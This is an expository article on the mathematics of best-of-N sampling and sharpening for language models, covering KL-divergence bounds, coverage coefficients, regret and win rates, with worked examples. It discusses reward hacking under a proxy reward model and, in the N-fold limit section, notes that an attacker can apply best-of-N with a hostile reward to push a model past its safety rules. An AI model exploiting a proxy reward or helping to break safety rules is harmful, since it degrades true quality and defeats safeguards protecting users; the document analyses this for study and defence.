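# Best-of-N Sampling and Sharpening: KL Bounds, Regret and the Limits Set by Coverage

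## Best-of-N, sharpening and the terms needed to analyze them

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better output from a language model without retraining it. A program draws N separate responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and returns the highest-scoring one. The scores usually come from a reward model, a second model trained on human judgments of earlier responses. Because the method needs only sampled text, it also works when the language model's weights are unavailable. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, give the example of a car manufacturer that adapts another company's in-car assistant to its own customers' feedback.

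Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a prompt from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models: "Do you know who the South African president is?" One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, since officeholders change. The person comparing the two preferred the second answer. With N = 4, best-of-N would treat this prompt as follows.

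1. Draw four responses from one language model, each independently of the others. Suppose two read "Jacob Zuma", one reads "Cyril Ramaphosa", and one names Ramaphosa and adds the advice to check.
2. Score all four with the reward model. Suppose the scores are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.
3. Return the response that scored 1 and discard the rest.

Best-of-N returns one of the sampled responses without correcting it or merging it with another. If all four draws had read "Jacob Zuma", the user would have received "Jacob Zuma".

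Developers use the method to answer prompts, and its use in coding agents is well documented. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reports a success rate of 60.6% for a single attempt and 66.4% when a scoring model chose among five attempts. According to R&D World, Anthropic reached 82% on the same benchmark in September 2025 with a similar procedure, which made several attempts in parallel, dropped the patches that broke visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to pick from the rest.

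Developers also use best-of-N to make training data. In rejection sampling, they sample many responses, keep the best, and fine-tune a model on them. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning. Meta trained Llama 2 partly this way, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2025). *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, samples several chains of reasoning from a teacher model and keeps the one that most helps a frozen scoring model predict the right item. If even the best chain does not help, it is dropped. *Marathoner* (2026) describes a similar method with a pass-or-fail score. The model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks, and the 40,820 attempts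 that passed every unit test became training data for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. This method keeps every success, whereas best-of-N would keep one response per prompt.

### Proxy reward and true reward

The base model is the language model that produces the N responses. Much of the literature calls it the reference policy and writes it π_ref. A policy is any rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) allows for a base model that has already been through instruction tuning and training on human feedback. Best-of-N is also a policy, since it returns each response with some probability, and at N = 1 it is the same as the base model.

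The true reward, r*, is the quality we want, such as whether a proof is correct or how much a reply helps the person who asked. The selection procedure has no access to r*, so it uses the proxy reward, r̂, which is the reward model's output.

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. Annotators see two responses to one prompt and mark the better one, which is easier than writing an ideal answer or assigning a grade. As Liu and colleagues explain, the standard assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) is that the probability of preferring response y to response y′ equals σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training then fits the score function that makes the recorded choices most likely. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score does not change the fit. Best-of-N uses even less information, because it picks the winner from the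 ranking alone. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, go further and conclude that when only comparisons are ever observed, it is unclear whether a numerical true reward exists at all, beyond the ordering. That doubt is one reason researchers disagree about how to judge the method.

The gap between the two rewards matters because it can widen as N grows. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Schweisthal and colleagues found that the proxy reward of the selected answer kept rising with N while accuracy peaked and then fell. This pattern is known as reward hacking.

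### Reward minus β times KL divergence

Much of the theory compares best-of-N with the solution of an explicit trade-off. For a fixed prompt, choose the policy π that maximizes

E_π[r̂(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Here E_π is the average over responses y drawn from π. The KL divergence is therefore the average log-ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base model, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The number β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model.

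Liu and colleagues give the usual reason for penalizing divergence from the base model, which is that an unrestrained policy drifts to responses that exploit weaknesses of the reward model. Beirami and colleagues add that a small KL divergence implies that the new policy largely keeps the base model's other capabilities. But the only reward in the objective is the proxy, so a policy can be optimal for the objective and still earn a low true reward.

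The exact solution is known:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) over all responses.

This is the tilted policy. It multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the proxy reward, then divides by Z so that they sum to one. Substituting this formula into the objective gives β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β) for every policy π. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only at π = π_β, so the tilted policy is optimal. A very large β leaves the base model almost unchanged, while a β near zero puts almost all probability on the response with the highest proxy reward.

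Suppose that the base model from the example can produce only three responses, with the following invented numbers.

| Response | Base model | Proxy reward | True reward | Tilted policy, β = 0.5 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jacob Zuma" | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| "Cyril Ramaphosa" | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Ramaphosa, with advice to check | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

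For the tilted policy, the three products are 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × exp(1) and 0.1 × exp(2), and Z is their sum, about 2.15. The average proxy reward rises from 0.25 under the base model to 0.53, and the KL divergence from the base model is about 0.30 nats. Best-of-4 returns "Jacob Zuma" only when all four draws are "Jacob Zuma", which has probability 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. It returns the answer with advice when at least one draw is that answer, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

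### Why nobody computes the tilted policy directly

With three responses, Z is a sum of three terms. A real model generates tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the number of possible responses of a given length is the vocabulary size raised to the power of that length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses 100 tokens long, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses, and computing Z exactly would require the proxy reward of every one.

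Generating the text token by token does not avoid the sum, because tilting the choice of the next token correctly requires the average of exp(r̂/β) over every continuation that the token allows. Searching for a single best response is not generally easier. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) shows that even finding a model's most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case. This means that no known algorithm finds it efficiently for every model, although computing the probability of a given response is easy.

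One can sample from the tilted policy without knowing Z by drawing a response from the base model, accepting it with probability exp((r̂(y) − R_max)/β), where R_max is the largest possible reward, and drawing again if it is rejected. The accepted responses follow the tilted policy exactly, but the number of draws needed can grow exponentially in R_max/β. If rewards run from 0 to 1, β is 0.1 and nearly all responses score close to 0, it takes an average of about exp(10), or 22,000, draws to get one accepted response. Reinforcement learning avoids this wait by training a new model to approximate the optimum. Best-of-N fixes the number of draws in advance, but the resulting policy may not match the tilted policy.

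### Regret, reward error and coverage

The comparator, π*, is a policy with high true reward that we would like to match, though it need not be the best possible policy. A policy's regret is the comparator's expected true reward minus the policy's. In the example, suppose the comparator chooses evenly between the two responses that name Ramaphosa. Its expected true reward is 1 and the base model's is 0.4, so the base model's regret is 0.6. The regret of best-of-4 is about 0.13.

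No selection procedure can keep regret low if the reward model is bad enough. Huang and colleagues (2025) measure its quality by the mean squared error

ε² = E_π_ref[(r̂(y) − r*(y))²],

with the average taken over the base model's own responses. In the table the proxy is wrong only about the plain "Cyril Ramaphosa", by 0.5, so ε² = 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. Averaging over the base model is reasonable in that developers commonly train reward models on such responses. It also means that an error on a rare response hardly counts. Take a worthless response that the base model produces once in a thousand draws and that the reward model scores at 1, above everything else. It adds only 0.001 to ε², yet best-of-1000 would return it about 63% of the time.

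How much such errors can hurt depends on how far one has to move from the base model, and coverage measures this. The coverage coefficient is

C = E_π*[π*(y)/π_ref(y)],

the average, over the comparator's responses, of how many times likelier the comparator makes them than the base model does. The uniform coverage coefficient, C∞, is the largest value of that ratio over all responses. For the comparator in the example the ratios are 0/0.6 = 0, 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67 and 0.5/0.1 = 5. Hence C = 0.5 × 1.67 + 0.5 × 5 ≈ 3.33, and C∞ = 5.

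If a comparator always gives the same response, both coverage coefficients equal one divided by the base model's probability of that response. This is also the average number of draws from the base model until the response first appears, which is 10 for the answer with advice.

C∞ can be much larger than C. In a modified version of the example, the base model produces the answer with advice with probability 0.0001 and the plain "Cyril Ramaphosa" with probability 0.3999, while the comparator gives them probabilities 0.01 and 0.99. The ratio for the answer with advice is 100, so C∞ = 100, but C is only about 3.45 because the comparator seldom produces that answer. Huang and colleagues (2025) expect C∞ to be much larger than C in general, and Sriraman and Block doubt that it stays bounded for reasonable comparators as language models write longer responses, at least outside tasks with right-or-wrong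 rewards. A guarantee that depends on C∞ is therefore weaker than the same guarantee with C.

The chi-squared divergence of the comparator from the base model is the average of (π*(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² over the base model's responses. It equals C − 1, which is 2.33 in the original example. Sriraman and Block use this convention, while Huang and colleagues (2025) define the divergence as half this value, so constants differ between the two papers.

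Coverage and squared error together bound the reward model's average absolute error on the comparator's responses. This equals the average, over the base model's responses, of the absolute error times π*/π_ref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most √(C · ε²). In the example, the bound is √(3.33 × 0.075) = 0.5, and the actual average error is 0.25. So if C is small, a reward model that is accurate on the base model's typical responses is also fairly accurate on the comparator's.

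### Counting cost in samples

Theorists also need a measure of computation that does not depend on hardware or network design. In the sample-and-evaluate setting, the measure is the number of complete responses an algorithm draws from the base model. The algorithm can use the models only to draw these responses and to read each one's score and its probability under the base model. Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced the setting for models that score their own responses, and their 2025 paper extended it to separate reward models.

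Best-of-N needs only the draws and their scores, so it works with the many commercial interfaces that do not reveal the probabilities. Counting draws is a crude measure, because it treats a ten-word reply and a long proof as the same amount of work. However, it lets us prove that every algorithm with this access needs some minimum number of samples. These lower bounds do not apply to an algorithm that reads the network's internal activations or steers it partway through a response.

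Sharpening is best-of-N selection with a self-reward, a score computed from the base model alone, such as the log-probability of the whole response. A developer can apply it to each user request, or fine-tune the model on the selected responses so that it needs only one draw per request. Sharpening helps only if the responses with the highest self-reward are good. In the table, the most likely response is "Jacob Zuma", which is wrong, so sharpening by log-probability would make that mistake more frequent.

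Researchers have used these definitions to make four arguments. The first is that best-of-N is near-optimal by KL. It compares the reward or win rate that best-of-N and the tilted policy achieve at a given divergence. (The win rate is the probability that a policy's response beats one drawn from the base model, with ties counted as half.) Much of that comparison relies on bounds from Beirami and colleagues. Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that best-of-N is suboptimal by regret, because when only C is small and C∞ may be large, on some problems no choice of N attains the lowest regret that another algorithm can guarantee. Sriraman and Block find that a well-tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when performance is measured by win rate instead of expected true reward. Huang and colleagues (2024) argue for self-improvement by sharpening, in which a model with sufficient coverage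 gets better at a task without outside feedback.

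## How far best-of-N moves from the base model

The KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model is log N − (N−1)/N if the N draws never repeat one another, whatever the prompt and the reward model. It is smaller, sometimes much smaller, when repeats are common. The same derivation also gives the chi-squared divergence, the coverage coefficient of best-of-N and the highest win rate achievable with N draws.

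### The winner's quantile

For a fixed prompt, we can sort the possible responses from lowest to highest proxy reward, assuming for now that no two have the same score. We then lay them end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, giving each a segment as long as its probability under the base model. In the running example, "Jacob Zuma" occupies the segment from 0 to 0.6, "Cyril Ramaphosa" the segment from 0.6 to 0.9, and the answer with advice the segment from 0.9 to 1. Drawing a response from the base model is then the same as picking a point u uniformly at random from the interval and returning the response whose segment contains it. The point u is the draw's quantile, its rank on a scale from worst to best.

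Best-of-N picks N such points and keeps the largest. The largest of N independent points lies at or below t only if all of them do, which has probability t^N. So if a response y occupies the segment from a to b, best-of-N returns it with probability

π_N(y) = b^N − a^N.

Beirami and colleagues derive the distribution this way. For "Cyril Ramaphosa" and N = 4 it gives 0.9⁴ − 0.6⁴, or about 0.53.

The winning point has density N·u^(N−1), the derivative of t^N at t = u. A single draw has density 1 everywhere, so this is the factor by which best-of-N multiplies the density at quantile u. With N = 4, the factor is 4 at the top, 0.5 at the median and 1 at u ≈ 0.63, so best-of-4 raises the density in the top 37% of the scale and lowers it below that.

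If every single response is very improbable, the segments are so short that this factor is practically the ratio π_N(y)/π_ref(y). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the winner's distribution:

KL = log N + (N−1) · E[log u] = log N − (N−1)/N,

because the average of log u at the winning point is −1/N.

| N | 4 | 16 | 100 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log N − (N−1)/N, in nats | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.62 | 5.91 |

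For large N the formula is close to log N − 1, so multiplying N by ten adds about 2.3 nats. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) uses the same density to work out which reward distributions make best-of-N exactly match the tilted policy.

### An upper bound that researchers used as an equality

For several years researchers treated the formula as the exact divergence for any language model. Beirami and colleagues list six papers that did so, starting with Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on summarization. They give a counterexample in which a model has two equally likely responses, with rewards 0 and 1.

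Best-of-4 returns the worse response only if all four draws are the worse one, so its probabilities are 1/16 and 15/16. The exact divergence is

(1/16) · log(1/8) + (15/16) · log(15/8) ≈ 0.459 nats,

while the formula gives 0.636. Raising N makes the disagreement worse. The most that best-of-N can do in this model is return the better response every time, which doubles that response's probability, so the KL divergence never passes log 2 ≈ 0.693. At N = 1000 the formula gives 5.91.

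The formula goes wrong because it includes movement that never shows up in the text. Within the segment of any one response, the winning point tends to lie toward the upper end. That counts as a departure from the uniform distribution of a single draw, but the user receives the same response wherever in the segment the point fell. Beirami and colleagues turn this into a proof. For a segment from a to b, the integral behind the formula exceeds the response's true contribution to the KL divergence by

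g(a, b) = (b^N − a^N) · KL(winning point within the segment ‖ uniform point within the segment).

A KL divergence is never negative, so neither is g. Adding up the segments gives

true KL = log N − (N−1)/N − (sum of g(a, b) over all responses),

and the formula is therefore an upper bound. In the two-response model with N = 4, the better response's segment accounts for 0.137 of the excess and the worse one's for 0.040. Together they make up the difference between 0.636 and 0.459. Since the bound holds for each prompt, it also holds for the average over any set of prompts.

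Researchers often compare methods by plotting reward or win rate against KL divergence. The mistake overstates the divergence, which makes best-of-N appear to move further from the base model for the same gain than it does, so its true curves are at least as good as the published ones.

### When the gap is small and when it is large

Beirami and colleagues summarize their results with a rule of thumb based on N times the winning response's base probability, which is the expected number of times that response appears among the N draws. The formula is accurate when this number is far below 1, but the gap can be large when it is far above 1.

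What they prove on the favorable side is somewhat weaker than the rule. The gap is at most

2N(N−1) · (sum of π_ref(y)² over all responses),

and the sum in parentheses is the probability that two independent draws coincide. If no response has probability above δ, the gap is at most 2N(N−1)δ, which is small only when N²δ is small. This is cautious. With 10,000 equally likely responses and N = 100, the bound allows a gap of 1.98 nats, but the actual gap is about 0.000004. Here Nδ is 0.01, so the rule of thumb gives the right answer where the proved bound says little. According to Beirami and colleagues, a 2022 derivation of the formula by Hilton and Gao had relied on such an assumption without stating it.

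Let ε* be the base model's probability of the response with the highest proxy reward. As N grows, best-of-N returns that response almost every time, and the true divergence levels off at log(1/ε*). The formula keeps growing like log N, so the gap between them grows without limit, roughly like log(Nε*). In the Ramaphosa example, ε* is 0.1, so best-of-N is never more than log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats from the base model, and best-of-4 is 0.52 nats from it.

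The divergence can also stall before it reaches its ceiling. Beirami and colleagues construct a model with five responses, in which the best has probability 0.0001 and the other four share the rest equally. The true divergence is 1.41 nats at N = 100 and 1.82 at N = 1000, while the formula gives 3.62 and 5.91. At both values of N, best-of-N mostly returns the second-best response. Once N passes about 10,000, it usually returns the best one, and the divergence climbs toward its ceiling of 9.21 nats.

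Which of these cases applies depends on the prompt. Two independent draws of a long essay will almost never match, so the formula is reliable for such prompts. Draws of a short factual answer often do match, and the formula can then be loose. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B IT, a language model from Google, on four hand-picked prompts, and for "What is the capital of France?" the formula was already loose at N ≈ 20. In one version of the test, the proxy reward was the log-probability of the response under the base model, which is one of the self-rewards used in sharpening. This reward makes the formula especially loose because it always selects the most probable response in the sample.

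### Estimating the divergence from samples

The exact divergence requires a sum over all possible responses, so Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate. Suppose first that ε*, the probability of the best response, is known. Treat that response exactly, and apply the no-repeats calculation to everything below it. The result is d_N(ε*), where

d_N(ε) = (1−ε)^N · [log N + (N−1)·log(1−ε) − (N−1)/N] + [1 − (1−ε)^N] · log([1 − (1−ε)^N]/ε).

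The first term covers the case where none of the N draws is the best response, and the second covers the case where at least one is. The true divergence is at most d_N(ε*), by the same argument as before.

In practice, we can't tell whether the best possible response is among the N draws, so the estimator replaces ε* with the base probability of the response that best-of-N selects. The estimate can vary between runs, but it always lies between 0 and log N − (N−1)/N. In the two-response model, both responses have probability 1/2, so the estimate for N = 4 is always 0.499. This is much closer to the true value of 0.459 than the 0.636 given by log N − (N−1)/N.

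Beirami and colleagues conjectured that the average of this estimate is never below the true divergence. They had no proof, but tens of thousands of randomly generated cases produced no counterexample. No later paper seems to have settled the question. However, a short argument from their own decomposition proves the conjecture:

1. The formula exceeds the true divergence by the sum of g(a, b) over all responses. It exceeds the average estimate by the sum of (b^N − a^N) · g(1−ε, 1), where ε = b − a is the response's base probability. The conjecture holds if each term of the second sum is at most the matching term of the first.
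2. Both terms contain the factor b^N − a^N. Without it, the first term is the divergence between the winning point and a uniform point on the segment from a to b. The second is the same divergence on a segment of equal length at the top of the scale, multiplied by a probability.
3. The density N·u^(N−1) grows at the relative rate (N−1)/u, which is slower nearer the top. It is therefore closer to uniform on the top segment, so the divergence there is smaller. Multiplying by a probability can only reduce it further.

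Unlike best-of-N, the estimator needs the base model's probability of the winning response. Its value can also vary a lot between runs when a rare, high-scoring response appears in some samples but not others, so a useful estimate requires averaging.

Soft best-of-N chooses among the N draws at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r̂/β). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds its KL divergence from the base model, and *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives a tighter bound that is easy to estimate from samples. The second paper also shows that, at any finite N, soft best-of-N stays closer to the base model than the tilted policy with the same β does. Ordinary best-of-N is the limit as β goes to zero, and its KL divergence has an upper bound that holds for all N only if the best response has positive probability.

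### A second proof, and other measures of distance

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives a proof of the KL bound that also covers tied rewards and infinitely many responses. The four-step proof relies on the data processing inequality: applying the same rule to two random quantities cannot increase the KL divergence between their distributions.

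1. Take a random number E from the exponential distribution with mean 1. Convert it to its quantile, then look up the proxy reward at that quantile of the base model's rewards. The result has the same distribution as the reward of a single draw.
2. This conversion never reverses the order of two numbers. Applied to the largest of N independent exponential numbers, it therefore gives the highest of N independent rewards.
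3. Convert each reward back into text by drawing from the base model's responses with that reward. The reward from step 1 becomes an ordinary draw, and the reward from step 2 becomes a best-of-N response, provided that best-of-N breaks ties at random.
4. The rule was the same in both cases, so the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model is at most the divergence of the largest exponential from a single one. A direct calculation gives log N − (N−1)/N.

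Equality holds if the conversion loses no information. Mroueh shows that this happens when there are infinitely many possible responses, each has its own reward, and the cumulative distribution of rewards is continuous and strictly increasing. With finitely many responses, the conversion always loses information because a range of exponential numbers maps to the same response. The exponential distribution is a convenience, and uniform numbers would give the same value.

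This proof also works for many measures of distance besides KL, because the data processing inequality holds for them too. For each one, Mroueh obtains a bound by calculating the distance between the largest of N exponentials and a single exponential. The table gives these bounds, their values for N = 4 and N = 100, and the exact values for best-of-4 in the two-response model.

| Measure | Upper bound | N = 4 | N = 100 | Two responses, N = 4 (exact) |
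|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the base model | log N − (N−1)/N | 0.64 | 3.62 | 0.46 |
| KL divergence in the reverse direction | N − 1 − log N | 1.61 | 94.4 | 0.73 |
| Chi-squared divergence | (N−1)²/(2N−1) | 1.29 | 49.3 | 0.77 |
| Total variation | (1/N)^(1/(N−1)) − (1/N)^(N/(N−1)) | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 2(√N − 1)²/(N+1) | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.28 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | log(N²/(2N−1)) | 0.83 | 3.92 | 0.57 |

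Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. The squared Hellinger distance sums the squared differences between the square roots of their probabilities. Rényi divergences are a family with a parameter α, and Mroueh's bound for each α is log(N^α/(α(N−1)+1))/(α−1). This bound approaches the KL bound as α approaches 1, and log N as α approaches infinity.

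The chi-squared bound matters most for what follows. Without repeats, the average of the squared ratio over the base model's draws is the integral of N²·u^(2N−2) from 0 to 1, which is N²/(2N−1). Subtracting 1 gives (N−1)²/(2N−1). This grows like N/2, whereas the KL divergence grows like log N, so a policy can look close to the base model in KL divergence but far from it in chi-squared divergence. Going from N = 100 to N = 1000 raises the KL bound from 3.62 to 5.91, but raises the chi-squared bound from 49 to 499.

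### The N-fold limit

Best-of-N cannot return a response that is not among the draws. The probability that a given response y appears at least once in N draws is at most N·π_ref(y), so

π_N(y) ≤ N · π_ref(y)

for every response and every reward model. Sriraman and Block prove this with any fixed rule for breaking ties. It also follows from the formula for the best-of-N distribution. The ratio π_N(y)/π_ref(y) equals (b^N − a^N)/(b − a), which expands into

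b^(N−1) + b^(N−2)·a + … + a^(N−1).

This is a sum of N terms, each at most 1. Schweisthal and colleagues use the expansion to estimate the ratio without access to the model's probabilities. The endpoint a is the probability that a fresh draw scores below y, and b is the probability that it scores no higher than y. One can estimate both by drawing more responses and counting how many meet each condition.

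Best-of-N multiplies a response's probability by close to N only if the response is both rare and near the top of the ranking. In the Ramaphosa example, the answer with advice has base probability 0.1, and best-of-4 raises this to 0.34, a factor of 3.4. The worthless but top-scoring response from the previous section has base probability 0.001, and best-of-1000 raises this to 0.632, a factor of 632.

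The N-fold limit applies to good and bad responses alike. If the base model gives a correct proof with probability one in a million, best-of-100 returns one with probability at most one in 10,000, even with a perfect reward model. The same bound holds for harmful responses with a combined probability of one in a million, however badly the reward model misjudges them. Beirami and colleagues point out that an attacker can use best-of-N with a hostile reward to make a model break its safety rules. Under the N-fold limit, the attacker needs at least 1/(2p) draws for an even chance of getting a response with base probability p.

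The uniform coverage coefficient of the best-of-N policy is the largest ratio of a response's probability under that policy to its probability under the base model, and it is at most N. The coverage coefficient C is the average of this ratio over the policy's own responses, so it is also at most N. Without repeats, C equals N²/(2N−1), or about N/2. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio, so its exponential is the ratio's geometric mean. For best-of-100 without repeats, the geometric mean is about 37, the ordinary mean is about 50, and the maximum is 100. Sriraman and Block use the limit on the maximum to bound the regret caused by errors in the reward model.

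### The win rate is at most N/(N+1)

A policy's win rate against the base model, as judged by the proxy reward, is the average quantile of its responses. Without repeats or tied rewards, the quantile u of a best-of-N response has density N·u^(N−1), so its average is N/(N+1). The limits for N = 4, 16, 100 and 1000 are 0.80, 0.94, 0.990 and 0.999.

Beirami and colleagues prove that, in general, best-of-N's win rate against the base model is at most N/(N+1). A counting argument gives the same result. If we draw N+1 responses from the base model and set one aside at random to represent it, best-of-N chooses from the other N. The response set aside has at least a 1/(N+1) chance of being the best or tied for best, so best-of-N beats it at most N/(N+1) of the time.

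- If a single response has the highest score, best-of-N loses only when that response is the one set aside. This has probability 1/(N+1), so the win rate is N/(N+1).
- If m responses share the highest score, with m at least 2, best-of-N always has one of them and never loses. It ties when the response set aside is also one of the m, which has probability m/(N+1), and each tie costs half a win. The expected cost is m/(2(N+1)), which is at least 1/(N+1).

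In the two-response model, the better response has a win rate of 0.75 against a fresh draw, because it beats the worse response and ties with itself, and the worse response has a win rate of 0.25. Best-of-4 therefore has a win rate of (15/16)·0.75 + (1/16)·0.25 ≈ 0.719, below the upper bound N/(N+1) = 0.8. As N grows, the win rate approaches 0.75, while N/(N+1) approaches 1. In general, the shortfall from N/(N+1) is at most (N−1)/2 times the probability that two draws coincide, and it tends to ε*/2, half the base probability of the best response. The error in the win-rate formula therefore stays bounded as N grows, unlike the error in the KL formula.

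These calculations use the proxy reward both to select the response and to judge it. The upper bound still holds when a different reward is used to judge, because no method that returns one of N draws can beat selecting by that reward directly. However, the equality no longer holds in general. If the proxy reward is unrelated to the true reward, selecting by it is no better than picking a draw at random, and the true win rate stays near 1/2 for every N.

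## The case that best-of-N is close to the optimal KL-regularized policy

The tilted policy has the highest average proxy reward of any policy at a given KL divergence from the base model. Best-of-N does not solve this optimization problem, but if draws do not repeat, its win rate is within 0.01 of the highest that any policy with the same KL divergence can reach. In some settings, its average proxy reward is also close to the maximum. If a small KL divergence protects the base model's other abilities, a more elaborate method can then improve little on best-of-N, except by using less computation per answer.

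Experiments came before the theory. Beirami and colleagues cite three studies in which best-of-N matched or beat KL-regularized reinforcement learning on plots of win rate against KL divergence. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, note the same pattern for reward against KL divergence. By definition, no policy earns a higher expected reward than the tilted policy at the same KL divergence, so the trained models must have fallen short of it.

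### Three responses

Beirami and colleagues give an example with three responses, which have base probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. To treat win rate as a reward, we score each response by its own win rate. This quantile score is the midpoint of the response's segment on the scale from 0 to 1. The segments end at 0.3, 0.9 and 1, so the scores are 0.15, 0.6 and 0.95. (The paper prints 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95, which does not match its own formula. With those scores the base model would have a win rate of 0.635 against itself.)

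| | Base model | Quantile score | Best-of-4 | Tilted policy with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst response | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.008 | 0.041 |
| Middle response | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.552 |
| Best response | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.344 | 0.408 |
| KL divergence, in nats | 0 | | 0.445 | 0.445 |
| Win rate | 0.5 | | 0.717 | 0.724 |

The tilted policy here uses the quantile score as its reward, with β ≈ 0.235. Best-of-4 achieves about 97% of the possible rise in win rate above 0.5, but with a different mix of responses. It almost never returns the worst response, while the tilted policy does so 4% of the time and compensates by returning the best response more often.

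Yang and colleagues prove that if a policy has at most the tilted policy's KL divergence from the base model, and its reward is lower by s, then its KL divergence from the tilted policy is at most s/β. In the example, s is 0.0077, so best-of-4 is at most 0.033 nats from the tilted policy.

### Win rate when draws never repeat

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, work out the comparison for any N. They assume that rewards are continuous and distinct, so that the N draws never coincide. The policy with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence multiplies the base model's density at quantile u by a factor proportional to exp(cu), where c = 1/β. Its win rate W and KL divergence are

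W = ((c−1)·exp(c) + 1) / (c·(exp(c) − 1)), KL = c·W − log((exp(c) − 1)/c).

For large c these are close to 1 − 1/c and log c − 1. At the KL divergence of best-of-N, c is then about N + 1, so the highest possible win rate is about N/(N+1), which is the win rate of best-of-N. The exact difference between the two win rates is 0.009 at N = 2, 0.004 at N = 4 and 0.0001 at N = 16.

These numbers don't depend on the prompt or the reward model, so the result also holds on average over any set of prompts. This makes it the strongest theorem in favor of best-of-N. Its main assumption is mild for long answers but fails for short factual ones, and in the three-response model the shortfall at N = 4 is about twice as large.

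### Reward can behave differently from win rate

The result does not carry over to the average reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with base probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. In this example, the average reward of best-of-N stays well below the highest possible for its KL divergence until N is about 50. At N = 4, it is 0.239, compared with 0.318 for the tilted policy with the same KL divergence. The base model's average reward is 0.086, so best-of-4 achieves only about two-thirds of the possible gain. Its win rate, however, is within 0.001 of the maximum for that KL divergence.

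This is because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the responses, while the tilted policy also depends on how far apart their rewards are. The top response in this model has five times the reward of the next one, but best-of-4 would return the same responses with the same probabilities if the top reward were 0.165 or 82.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, identify a reward for which best-of-N is exactly optimal. When draws don't repeat, best-of-N multiplies the density at quantile u by N·u^(N−1), which equals N·exp((N−1)·log u). It is therefore the tilted policy for the reward log u, with β = 1/(N−1). When draws can repeat, the reward needs a correction of at most (log N)/(N−1). Under a logarithmic reward, moving from quantile 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the reward as much as moving from 1 to 0.5, so avoiding the worst responses matters more than finding the best. This is why best-of-4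 had such a low probability of the worst response in the first table. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that avoiding the worst responses and relying on ranks make best-of-N more robust to reward hacking.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar ask when best-of-N matches the tilted policy for the proxy reward itself. With continuous rewards, the match is exact only if the proxy reward is a constant plus a multiple of log u. This means that the reward has a maximum and that a random draw's shortfall from it is exponentially distributed. If the mean shortfall is μ, then best-of-N is the tilted policy with β = μ/(N−1). With a finite vocabulary, the match is still close. For d equally likely responses with the same logarithmic reward, the KL divergence between the two policies is about N/(8(N−2)d²), or 0.000016 nats when N = 10 and d = 100.

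### Long responses

Other theorems drop the condition on the shape of the rewards and instead apply in the limit of very long responses. Yang and colleagues assume that the model draws a response's m tokens independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum over tokens. They let N grow with length as exp(δm), where δ is the KL divergence allowed per token. As m grows, the winning response has almost exactly the token frequencies that the tilted policy would produce. The KL divergence between the best-of-N and tilted policies, divided by m, goes to zero.

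This result is weaker than it may sound because it divides the KL divergence by m. Suppose the tokens are 100 fair coin flips and each head earns one point. With δ = 0.1, N is exp(10), or about 22,000. The tilted policy flips coins that land heads 72% of the time, so it averages 72 heads, with a standard deviation of 4.5. The best of 22,000 draws has about 70 heads, with a standard deviation of only 1.4. The KL divergence between the two policies is about 0.87 nats, or 0.009 per token. The total grows with response length, roughly like half the logarithm of m, because the tilted policy's spread widens and the best-of-N policy's hardly does.

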